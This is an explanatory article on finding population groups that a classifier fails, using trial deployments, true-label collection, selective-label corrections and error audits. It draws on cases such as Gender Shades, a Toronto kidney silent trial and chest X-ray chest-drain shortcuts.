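# Finding the groups a classifier fails by trial deployment and inspection of its errors

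## Why average accuracy hides failing groups, and what the loop does about it

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to a category. A hospital might use one to mark X-rays as "fracture" or "no fracture", and Amsterdam piloted one to sort welfare applications into "investigate" and "do not investigate". To build most modern classifiers, developers collect past cases, label each with the answer taken as correct (its true label), and run a training procedure that adjusts the classifier until its outputs match most of the labels.

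Developers score a classifier by running it on labelled cases kept out of training and counting its mistakes. The error rate is the share of cases it gets wrong, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. A mistake can be a false positive (a case wrongly flagged, such as an honest applicant sent to investigators) or a false negative (a case wrongly passed over, such as a missed fracture). Both count equally towards the error rate, even when one does far more harm than the other.

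Since the error rate is an average, it depends on who is in the sample. A group is any set of people or cases that share a describable trait: applicants over 60, say, or X-rays from a portable machine. If several groups cover all the cases without overlapping, the overall error rate *e* is

*e* = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + *p*₃*e*₃ + …

where each *p* is a group's share of the cases and the *e* beside it is the error rate within that group. A group that makes up 2% of the cases has a weight of 0.02, so even a dreadful error rate inside it barely moves the total.

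Suppose a city tests a classifier in a trial deployment, running it on real incoming cases to learn how it behaves, whether or not its outputs affect the people concerned. The city obtains true labels for 10,000 cases and finds 500 errors. Of the 10,000 cases, 200 come from a group that nobody thought to examine, and the classifier gets 60 of those wrong.

| | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
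| Hidden group | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 440 | about 4.5% |
| All cases | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The city sees only the bottom row. The overall error rate would be 4.4% if the classifier got all 200 of the hidden group's cases right and 6.4% if it got them all wrong, a difference of only two percentage points. The city also can't tell that 5% is higher than the 4.5% rate for everyone else, because computing the 4.5% requires knowing which cases to leave out. The 200 people form a vulnerable group, one for which the classifier's errors are markedly more frequent or more harmful than for others.

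In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose. They used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in 20 broad classes, each made up of five subclasses, and trained a classifier using only the broad classes as labels. Then they removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data and trained again. Accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell from 69% to 65%, while accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%.

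Even with all the training data, the classifier could score more than 30 points lower on the worst subclass than on its broad class as a whole. To check whether chance explained the spread, the researchers shuffled the subclass labels at random within each broad class. The variance between subclasses shrank by 66% on average, so most of the spread was real. They call this hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unrecognised subsets on which the classifier may do badly. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a January 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, lists it among the field's recurring failures and notes that it often comes to light only when someone breaks the results down by tumour type, stage or scanner.

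### Gender Shades

The best-known case involving people is an audit of commercial face software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three products, from Microsoft, IBM and the China-based company Face++, that guess whether a person in a photograph is male or female. The test used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist decided each person's skin type. The error rates were as follows.

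| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A vendor could truthfully have advertised accuracy of 88% to 94%. Breaking the results down by one trait at a time would have helped, but not enough. Face++ handled darker-skinned men better than any other group, yet its 16.5% error rate on all darker-skinned people suggests a problem with dark skin in general. Photo quality does not explain the gap. On the South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting, all of the Microsoft product's errors were on darker-skinned women.

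The parliamentary portraits made the failure easier to see than the benchmarks then in use would have. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the parliamentarians but only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a face benchmark the US government released in 2015. If we use IJB-A's proportions in the formula above and keep each group's error rate as Buolamwini and Gebru measured it, Microsoft's overall error rate drops from 6.3% to about 2.2%, and IBM's from 12.1% to about 5.1%.

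Face datasets still underrepresent dark skin. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts faces into ten skin tones. When its developers ran it on several widely used datasets, they found no significant presence of the five darkest tones in any of them, including those built for testing fairness. These figures are one classifier's estimates and include its errors, but a shortage that large would leave an auditor with few dark faces to test on. Microsoft, whose product was in the original audit, announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that new customers would lose access to gender detection from June 21, 2022, citing the risk of misuse, including discrimination, as a reason.

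Buolamwini and Gebru fixed the four groups in Gender Shades before they ran the test, so they didn't have to discover the failing group. They worked from outside, through the companies' public interfaces. They had good grounds for choosing those groups, since earlier government tests had found lower accuracy on women's faces, and default camera settings favour lighter skin. Without such a suspicion, nobody would have built a benchmark with those labels.

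### Why designers cannot test every group in advance

Testing every group, suspicious or not, soon takes too many labelled cases, as Ha (2022) explains in *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems*. If the first recorded attribute can take *m*₁ values, the second *m*₂ and so on, there are *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃ × … combinations, such as "female, black and married". If measuring one group takes *K* labelled cases, measuring them all takes *K* times the number of combinations.

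If a city records sex (2 values), race (5) and marital status (4), it has 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 groups. At 100 labelled cases per group it needs 4,000 labels, which it might manage. Adding six age bands raises this to 240 groups and 24,000 labels, and adding five kinds of employment status raises it to 1,200 groups and 120,000 labels. The trial in the example produced only 10,000 cases, or about eight per group if spread evenly. A group with eight cases and an error rate of 5% will show no errors about two times in three, so the city would learn almost nothing about most groups.

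The count also leaves out broader groups that the classifier might fail, such as married women of any race, age or employment status. Allowing each attribute the extra value "any" raises the number of groups to 3 × 6 × 5 × 7 × 6 = 3,780, or 3,779 without the one that includes everybody. The broader groups need no additional labels, since one case can count towards many of them, but they add to the number of groups to check.

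A smarter search can reduce the labeling needed. Ha's method labels cases for a few combinations, fits a statistical model to predict which untested combinations are likely to be worst, and labels cases from those next. On census data, with classifiers that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, it found the worst group after about 100 group evaluations. Random and exhaustive search took far longer.

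A search over recorded attributes cannot find a group whose defining trait nobody recorded. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022) point out that an image classifier might fail on a particular pose, background or lighting condition, and few datasets carry labels for these. They trained their own classifier on the task from Gender Shades, guessing gender from faces, and used an algorithm to find concentrations of errors without any information about groups. It found faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow or partly covered, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. A test by gender and skin type would have missed the first three groups.

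Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues compared the two approaches on chest X-rays in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. Accuracy differed only modestly between groups based on the 20 recorded attributes, which included sex, age and other illnesses. An algorithm that grouped similar images found sets on which the classifier scored below 60%, compared with about 90% on most sets. This is good evidence that recorded attributes can miss the worst failures, but the gap may be exaggerated because the algorithm also used the classifier's predictions to form the sets, which can by itself concentrate errors in a few of them. The sets also did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity, so it is unclear how a hospital would describe them or which patients it should worry about.

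### Three ways to look for a failing group

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues distinguish three methods, which differ in who has to think of the group and when.

Experts can label more subclasses beforehand, an approach called schema completion. A professional body can agree on a list of the subclasses that matter, and every developer can then report results for each one. This worked well for a hip-fracture classifier. It caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but a radiologist's labels revealed that it caught only 90.0% of the subtle ones. However, the method misses failures on subclasses that aren't on the list, and labelling everything on a long list is slow or impossible.

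In an error audit, a person looks for patterns in the classifier's mistakes. The auditor doesn't need a list of groups and has to label only the traits that look suspicious. A radiologist found this way that a chest X-ray classifier was missing untreated collapsed lungs. But the result depends on one person noticing what the errors have in common, which they may fail to do, and a rare group may produce too few errors to form a visible pattern.

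The third method uses an algorithm to search for failing groups. Most such programs work on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent images or texts so that similar items lie close together. The program gathers similar cases with many errors among them into a slice, which may or may not match a real group. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* calls these programs "slice discovery methods". They save labour and depend less on the auditor's first impression, but they can separate only what the embedding separates, and someone must still inspect each slice to work out what its cases have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that the performance of these methods varied and saw no guarantee that they would detect the groups that matter.

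### The loop

The loop centres on the error audit, with algorithms as an aid. Reading errors is efficient because a failing group makes up a larger share of the errors than of the cases. Its share of the errors equals its share of the cases multiplied by its error rate and divided by the overall error rate. For the hidden group in the example, this is 0.02 × 0.30 / 0.05 = 0.12. A reader will therefore find about twelve cases from the group in 100 errors, compared with about two in 100 of the city's cases chosen at random.

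The steps run in this order:

1. Run the classifier on real incoming cases in a trial deployment.
2. Obtain true labels for some of the cases, watching for selective labels, that is, labels that exist only where someone took a particular decision, such as to investigate.
3. Select the errors that a person will read.
4. Look for a trait that many of them share, by eye or with a slice discovery method.
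5. Test on other labelled cases whether the suspected group really has a higher error rate.
6. Collect more labelled examples of the group if it does.
7. Retrain the classifier with the new examples included.
8. Repeat the process with the retrained classifier, which may still fail other groups or have begun to fail new ones.

*Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) automates a shorter cycle. Its auditor is a learning algorithm that tries to predict the classifier's residual (predicted probability minus true label) for each case in an audit sample, a set of labelled cases not used to train the classifier. If the auditor succeeds, the classifier is wrong in some systematic way, and the procedure corrects the predictions accordingly. It then audits again, ideally on a fresh sample, and stops when the strongest remaining pattern in the residuals falls below a set threshold. Kim and colleagues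 skip collecting data and retraining because data from minority groups are often scarce and a client who buys a classifier as a service cannot retrain it. The full loop therefore suits an organisation that controls its own training data and can collect more.

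## Running the trial, obtaining true labels and choosing which errors to read

An organisation can run a trial deployment in three ways. The first is a silent trial, which hospitals often call shadow mode. The classifier processes cases as they arrive, but the existing process continues and nobody handling the cases sees the classifier's outputs. The second is a silent trial with expert re-checks, in which specialists review some of the cases and record the right answer, with no consequences for the people concerned. The third is a live pilot, in which staff see the outputs and may act on them.

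| Form of trial | Where true labels come from | What developers can learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Whatever the existing process records | Error rates on current cases, technical faults | Errors on cases for which nobody records an answer |
| Silent with expert re-checks | Experts who review chosen cases | False positives and false negatives on any case the experts review | How staff would respond to the outputs |
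| Live pilot | Outcomes after staff have acted | Effects on decisions, workload and complaints | What would have happened without the classifier, unless there is a comparison group |

Medical developers usually start with a silent trial, in which the model runs on incoming cases but clinicians don't see its outputs. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends a silent study before any live use, then a comparison of clinicians working with and without the AI. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, a silent trial can test accuracy, technical reliability and data compatibility, but cannot directly establish whether pathologists would save time. Silent trials are also easier to get permission for. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, NHS hospitals tested software that prioritises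 chest X-rays. Because radiologists never saw the outputs, local governance teams could approve the trial as a service evaluation.

Expert re-checks take more work because somebody has to read the cases. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that searches clinical notes for harmful immune reactions to treatment. The system ran silently for three months in 2025 on 884 notes. Its outputs matched human review of the reaction's severity on 549 notes (62%), which left 335 disagreements to examine, some of which may be the reviewers' mistakes.

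A live pilot is the only one of the three that exposes problems in how people use a classifier, such as deferring to it when it is wrong. But it changes the labels. If a warning prompts doctors to treat a patient who then recovers, the records show a warning followed by no emergency, which looks like a false positive. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, report evidence that a successful system can appear to get worse for this reason. Only 18 studies met the criteria for their review of how clinical AI performs after development, and few of those followed a system in live use. Silent trials have no standard design, but the one described next is among the better documented.

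### A silent trial at a children's hospital

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a classifier at The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The classifier used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had an obstruction that would need surgery. From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded its predictions, while the clinical team treated the patients as usual without seeing the predictions.

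In the table, sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the classifier flagged, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it did not flag. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
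| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same cases, with age and side of the body added as inputs | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same cases, original classifier, images converted to the original file format | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial the classifier flagged all 523 kidney scans, 387 of them wrongly, because the image format had changed. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs and read them back in, most of the lost performance returned. They had first suspected a change in the patients. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right, but giving the classifier each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped.

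It makes sense to rule out technical faults that affect every case before looking for patterns in the errors. An error audit that started by looking for a failing group would have found two plausible candidates here, both based on real differences, but neither was the main problem.

After retraining, Kwong and colleagues compared groups by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was at least 95% in every group where they could measure it. For girls it was 100%, but the second trial contained only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls. A classifier that caught 70% of such cases would catch all six about 12% of the time.

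A larger and more recent trial had the same difficulty. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, silently ran a system that predicts emergencies, such as cardiac arrest, among children in intensive care. Over 90 days it covered 1,005 patients and caught 73% of 99 emergencies at least an hour ahead, compared with 39% for the hospital's existing automated tool. The system caught 83% of emergencies among white patients and 57% among Black patients. This difference was not statistically significant (P = .07), and Tweedy and colleagues concluded that the system "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups", though they noted that small numbers limited the test. We think a gap of 26 points, with a range of 33% to 81% for Black patients, is better described as unresolved. Tweedy and colleagues left out groups with fewer than ten emergencies.

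Silent trials can therefore be too small to show whether a classifier is fair to a group, even when the hospital records who belongs to it. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) consider the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap in knowledge about clinical AI.

### Selective labels

Both hospitals eventually learned what happened to most of their patients, but many organisations don't learn the outcomes of most of their cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail, where the court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The true labels are therefore selective. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that accuracy computed from the available labels may be too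 high where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

A city that investigates only the welfare applications its classifier flags has the same problem. Suppose the 500 errors in the running example break down as follows.

| | Cases | Errors | Errors from the hidden group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 300 false positives | 15 |
| Passed over | 9,000 | 200 false negatives | 45 |
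| All | 10,000 | 500 | 60 |

If the city investigates only the 1,000 flagged cases, it finds 300 errors and no false negatives. The hidden group accounts for 5% of these errors, but 12% of all errors. The city never sees three quarters of the group's errors, however carefully it reads the others.

Missing labels also distort comparisons between known groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure the gap between groups only among accepted people. An alternative is to train a second model to predict the missing labels and measure the gap on those. We would be wary of this when searching for unknown groups, since the second model is trained on the same incomplete records and could fail on the same people.

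A random audit sample is a more reliable repair. The city picks some of the passed-over cases by lottery and investigates them as well. It then weights each labelled case by the inverse of its chance of being labelled. If case *i* had a chance π*ᵢ* of receiving a true label, then

estimated number of errors = sum of 1/π*ᵢ* over all labelled cases that the classifier got wrong.

Suppose the city investigates every flagged case (π = 1) and a random 900 of the 9,000 others (π = 0.1). It should find 300 false positives and about 20 false negatives. Each false negative found represents ten, so the estimate is 300 × 1 + 20 × 10 = 500 errors, or 5% of the 10,000 cases, which is the true error rate. Without the weights, the city would divide 320 errors by 1,900 labelled cases and get 17%.

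The estimate is right on average, but any single sample will be somewhat off. With 900 audited cases, the estimated number of false negatives would usually fall between about 120 and 280. With only 90, the city would expect to find two false negatives, each counting as a hundred in the estimate, and would have about a one in eight chance of finding none.

Weighting also requires that every case have some chance of being labelled and that the city know that chance. Corbin and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated several ways patients might come to be labelled. Weighting recovered performance in the full population when the chances were correctly specified. In their study of classifiers already in use, whose outputs influence which patients get tested, adding some random selection to the deployment and then weighting recovered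 the true performance.

When a lottery decides who gets a label, the city knows the chances because it set them. When doctors or caseworkers decide, someone has to estimate the chances from recorded data, and the decision may have depended on things nobody recorded. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong.

They studied classifiers that read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Only an invasive test confirms the diagnosis. Some forms of the disease don't show on an ECG, but doctors may order the test anyway because of the patient's symptoms or blood results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs have one of these forms, and doctors test 80 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy patients. The disease rate is then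 47% (80 of 170) among tested patients and 2.4% (20 of 830) among untested ones. If these forms are equally common among patients with abnormal ECGs, and doctors test nearly all of those patients, the rate among those tested is close to 10%. A classifier trained only on tested patients would therefore learn to associate a normal ECG with a higher risk of these forms.

Something like this seems to have happened with real data. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on tested patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass. The models reached an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770 on tested patients, but only 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance, at predicting serious heart events within 30 days among untested patients. The outcomes differ because untested patients have no test result, and this could explain some of the drop. It can't easily explain all of it, since models trained on forms of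 the disease that do show on an ECG reached 0.680 to 0.709 on untested patients.

### Labels that arrive late

Some true labels arrive on their own, but only after a delay. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, contrasts credit-card fraud, which customers eventually report, with hate speech on web pages. If a classifier labels a hateful page as harmless, the classifier's owner usually never finds out.

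In the Toronto trial, the true label was whether the child had surgery. Doctors typically monitor these infants by ultrasound every three to six months for several years, so a child who has not yet had surgery may still need it, and a correct early warning can look like a false positive until the operation. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the label also depends on the parents' preferences and the surgeon's judgement. Some of the classifier's apparent errors might be cases where another surgeon would have operated.

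An organisation that uses the labels it has so far will over-represent cases that resolve quickly, which is another form of selective labelling. It can avoid this by fixing a follow-up period, say twelve months, and counting only cases for which the full period has passed. If that takes too long, it can use an earlier outcome that correlates with the one it cares about, which *AI as an intervention* suggests for silent trials, or ask experts to judge the cases now. But these substitute labels may be less accurate for some groups than for others, and an auditor could then mistake errors in the labels for errors by the classifier.

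### Choosing which errors to read

Error rates describe sets of cases, because the classifier is either right or wrong on a single case. An error rate of 30% in a set of 200 people, for example, means that 60 of them got an incorrect output. Once the auditor has the true labels, they can rank single cases by something other than accuracy, such as the classifier's confidence, or look for sets of cases with a high error rate. The two methods lead to different cases.

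The simplest method is to draw errors at random. The groups then appear in roughly the proportions in which they contribute errors, provided that the auditor accounts for any weights. In the audit sample example, the city has 300 false positives and 20 false negatives, so a random draw from them would be about 94% false positives, although false positives make up only 60% of all errors. The city would do better to read the two kinds separately.

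Another method ranks cases by loss, which measures how far the classifier's predicted probability was from the true label. A common version is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the classifier gave to the true label. The loss is 0.9 when *q* is 40% and 4.6 when *q* is 1%. Starting with the highest losses means reading the most confident mistakes first, which seems efficient.

A wrong label on an easy case produces the same high loss as a confident error. Suppose that 100 of the city's 500 errors are really labelling mistakes on cases that the classifier got right. Suppose also that the classifier is more than 99% confident on 80% of the cases it gets right, but on only 5% of those it gets wrong. Then 80 of the labelling mistakes have a loss above 4.6, along with 20 of the 400 real errors. The top 100 cases on the list are 80% labelling mistakes, compared with 20% in a random draw. If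 the hidden group's errors are real and the classifier is no more confident in them than in other real errors, about three of them make the top 100, compared with twelve in a random draw of 100.

Ambiguous cases cause a similar problem. Suppose experts label 5% of a set of near-identical X-rays "fracture" and the rest "no fracture". The best possible classifier would give each X-ray a 5% probability of fracture. Those labelled "fracture" would each have a loss of 3.0 and rank high on the list, though more training data could not fix them. Such disagreement is common in medicine. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that pathologists differ considerably on some tasks, and suggests using the consensus of several experts, additional laboratory tests or the patient's eventual outcome as the true label.

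A high-loss list is useful for finding bad labels. An auditor who wants to use it to find groups should first have someone else relabel the cases without seeing the classifier's output. That person should also relabel some correctly classified cases, because relabelling only the errors can lower the measured error rate but never raise it.

The remaining method is to look for regions with many errors. For each case, a program finds the most similar cases, usually by comparing embeddings, and calculates the share that the classifier got wrong. An isolated labelling mistake among correctly classified neighbours no longer stands out, but a case from the hidden group does if its neighbours also belong to the group. Slice discovery methods build on this idea.

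The choice of region size is a tradeoff between false leads and the risk of missing a small group. Outside the hidden group, the error rate is about 4.5%. If errors there fall at random and each region contains ten cases, about 0.9% of regions will have three or more errors by chance. With one region around each of 9,800 cases, that makes about 85 false leads. Regions of 50 cases would almost never reach a 30% error rate by chance, but they would mix a small group with many other cases. If all 20 members of a group with a 30% error rate fell into one region of 50, the region's error rate would be only about 15%.

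Of the three, a random draw seems to us the best place to start. It doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence or the quality of the embedding, and it is the only one whose proportions an auditor can interpret directly. However, it works less well for small groups.

### How many errors to read

A random sample of 100 errors will contain about 12 from the hidden group, six times as many as its share of all cases would predict, though chance could easily put the number between 6 and 18. That is enough for an attentive reader to notice the group, provided the files show what its members have in common.

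Now suppose the errors also include some from a second group, a tenth the size, with the same 30% error rate. It has 20 members and accounts for 6 of the 500 errors. To expect *k* errors from a group, an auditor must read

*n* = *k* × *e* / (*p* × *e*ᵍ)

randomly chosen errors, where *e* is the overall error rate, *p* the group's share of cases and *e*ᵍ its error rate.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
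|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected number in 100 random errors | 12 | 1.2 |
| Errors to read to expect five from the group | 42 | 417 |
| Labelled cases needed to supply those errors | about 830 | about 8,300 |

In a random sample of 100 errors, the smaller group would appear once or not at all about two thirds of the time. One case can't form a pattern, so the auditor would pass over it. Reading all 500 errors would turn up only six from this group. The city would need about 100,000 labelled cases to get as many errors from the smaller group as from the larger one.

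Even twelve similar errors mean little until the auditor knows how common the shared trait is among correctly classified cases. To find out, the auditor has to read a random sample of those cases and record the same traits for them. If 40 of the 100 errors come from people who rent their homes, but renters also make up 40% of the correctly classified cases, then the classifier fails renters no more often than other people. The hidden group accounts for only 12 of the 100 errors, but it also accounts for only 140 of the 9,500 correctly classified cases, or 1.5%, so it is eight times as common among the errors.

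In the intensive-care trial, half of the emergencies that the system missed occurred within 25 hours of the child's admission, whereas the median for those it caught was 151 hours. The system caught 80% of the emergencies that occurred at least 16 hours after admission. Part of the reason may be that an alert counted only if it came at least an hour before the emergency, which leaves little time when a child deteriorates soon after arriving. Few people would list recently admitted children in advance as a group to check for fairness, and reading only the missed emergencies would not have shown that their timing was unusual.

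### Reaching errors that a sample misses

Random sampling becomes impractical when the important errors are very rare. Attenberg and colleagues worked on classifiers that kept advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. If fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier misses 5% of those, someone would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one false negative, and would also find about 1,000 false positives.

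The researchers instead paid people to look for the mistakes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for money, submitted web addresses that they thought the classifier would get wrong. They earned one cent for five addresses, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each real mistake. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, checked the submissions.

At first, workers had to wait up to several hours to find out whether they had succeeded, so the researchers let them see the classifier's output immediately. The workers then submitted mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, since these were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some submitted random addresses and claimed the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the task in two, one for each kind of error, and paid larger bonuses for errors the classifier had made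 with higher confidence.

The comparison was with a standard check, in which people inspect a random sample containing equal numbers of pages from each level of confidence.

| Classifier | Share of inspected pages that were errors, standard check | Share of submitted pages that were errors, Beat the Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |

A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors from the standard check were pages it had narrowly misclassified. To test whether the workers had just found unrelated oddities, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model to distinguish false positives from false negatives among the errors workers found. It did well, which suggests that these errors shared patterns. The same model did poorly on errors from the standard check,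 so the two methods were finding different kinds of mistakes.

These results support adding paid searchers to a random sample, but not replacing the sample with them. The 27% is the searchers' success rate, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier fails on ordinary pages. Weighting can't correct for this, because nobody knows the chance that a worker would think of a given page. The method also needs cases that outsiders can look up, which rules out welfare files.

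A classifier's users can also report its errors. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, propose collecting users' short descriptions of how or why it went wrong. Their program, Deblinder, extracts common phrases from the reports and places related ones near each other on a map, so a developer can explore them, form a theory and test it on new images.

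Deblinder was tested on a classifier that detects whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses, with an overall accuracy above 99%. Crowd workers looked at images it had got wrong and wrote 163 reports on what they thought the cause was. Ten AI practitioners then used Deblinder to look for patterns. Seven suspected that the classifier failed on glasses with thin, clear or no rims, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected covered eyes.

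Cabrera and colleagues then collected 673 new images of people with clear glasses or covered faces, and retrained the classifier with these added to the original data. For comparison, they retrained it with either 644 general images of people with and without glasses or 600 more images from the original dataset. The classifier retrained with the targeted images did best at almost every training set size. Its advantage shrank as the original data grew to tens of thousands of images, which is unsurprising because only a few hundred images were added.

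The experiment supports the claim that ordinary people's descriptions can lead developers to useful new data. It is weaker evidence that users will find errors that a sample has missed, because the researchers already had the errors and showed them to the crowd workers. In real use, people would have to notice the mistakes themselves, so they would need to see the outputs and be able to recognise a wrong one. A silent trial produces no user reports because users don't see the outputs. Even when they do, an applicant wrongly sent to investigators may well complain, but one who should have been sent and wasn't has little reason to.

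Cabrera and colleagues also warn that failure reports describe only the classifier's mistakes. Several people may blame clear frames when the classifier handles most clear frames correctly, or when it actually failed because the glasses sat low on the face. A developer with these reports, like an auditor with 100 errors, needs correctly classified cases for comparison.

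## Finding a pattern in the errors

An auditor who has collected errors, and some correctly classified cases to compare them with, can look for a trait the errors share, either by eye or with a program. The best-known discovery made by eye is that a chest X-ray classifier was missing untreated collapsed lungs.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a chest X-ray classifier using stored images rather than a live deployment. The images came from a public dataset of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The classifier, another researcher's reconstruction of a published model, checked for 14 conditions. A radiologist read examples of the false positives and false negatives and noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no chest drain, a tube inserted to let trapped air out of the chest. The radiologist then recorded whether a drain was visible for every collapsed lung in the test set,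 and the team measured the classifier's performance on the two groups separately.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUROC | Share of the classifier's alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain (80%) | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain (20%) | 0.77 | 60% |

AUROC compares positive cases with negative ones. An 80–20 average of the two groups' AUROCs would be 0.91, not 0.87, so the researchers probably compared each group with a different set of negative X-rays. This doesn't affect the main finding, a large gap between the groups.

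The classifier probably learned a shortcut. Most collapsed lungs in the data came with a drain, which is much easier to see than the collapse itself, so a classifier can score well by detecting drains. But a drain means that a doctor has already found the problem. The classifier was therefore weakest on untreated patients, who needed it most because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

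Suppose the classifier catches 90% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 60% of those without. If 80 of 100 collapsed lungs have a drain, it misses 8 of those 80 and 8 of the other 20. Untreated patients, who have no drain, are then a fifth of the cases but half of the misses. A reader without medical training would probably still not notice the missing drains, since nothing looks odd about an X-ray with no tube in it.

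### Hip fractures and the medical algorithmic audit

An audit can also find a failing group in a classifier that beats doctors overall. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system for the detection of proximal femoral fractures* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC of 0.994 for a hip-fracture classifier, compared with an average of 0.969 for radiologists. The researchers inspected the classifier's errors and found a cluster on abnormal bones, such as those thickened and deformed by Paget's disease.

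In the earlier hip-fracture study, the labels that showed the classifier was weak on subtle fractures also showed it was weak on fractures through the neck of the thigh bone, of which it caught 91.1%. But Paget's disease is a condition of the patient's skeleton rather than a type of fracture, so no list of fracture types would include it.

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) set out a full procedure in *The medical algorithmic audit*. It has six stages:

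1. Scoping: the auditors define what the system is for and what harm its errors could do.
2. Mapping: they trace how the system fits into patients' care and list the ways each part could fail.
3. Collecting artefacts: they gather the documents, data and earlier test results they need.
4. Testing: they look for errors in the three ways described below.
5. Reflection: they rank the failures by risk and decide what the developers or the clinic should do about them.
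6. Post-audit: they report the results and plan the next audit.

Testing begins with exploratory error analysis, in which auditors read false positives and false negatives and look for common features. They also measure performance in groups chosen beforehand or suggested by the errors, and try to make the system fail. Ranking the failures matters because a few missed fractures in patients with Paget's disease might deserve more attention than a much larger number of false alarms that a doctor can quickly dismiss.

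### A classifier without the weakness

The chest-drain failure is not inevitable. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial chest X-ray classifier on 2,557 cases labelled by specialist radiologists. Its overall AUROC for ordinary collapsed lungs was 0.981. Its performance was no more than 0.05 below that for patients with a drain, without a drain, with fractures, with air under the skin, lying down, or upright.

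The makers had trained this classifier to recognise a comprehensive list of findings, not just 14. That may have helped it tell a drain from a collapse, though the study did not test this. Several of the researchers worked for the company that sells the product. The researchers tested groups they had chosen in advance, so they showed that the classifier lacked the known weaknesses but could not rule out others.

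Another team avoided the shortcut by removing every image with a chest drain. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* reports AUROCs above 0.94 for classifiers developed this way. A team can do this only if it already knows about the drains. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, cite a 2025 comparison which found that eight large image models still used chest drains as a cue for collapsed lungs.

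### Searching with a program

A person can read a few hundred errors attentively, but not tens of thousands. They may also see a pattern that they expected to see. Slice discovery methods usually work in four steps:

1. Embed the cases, that is, turn each one into a list of numbers.
2. Cluster the cases by similarity and, in most newer methods, by the kind of error as well.
3. Rank the clusters by error rate.
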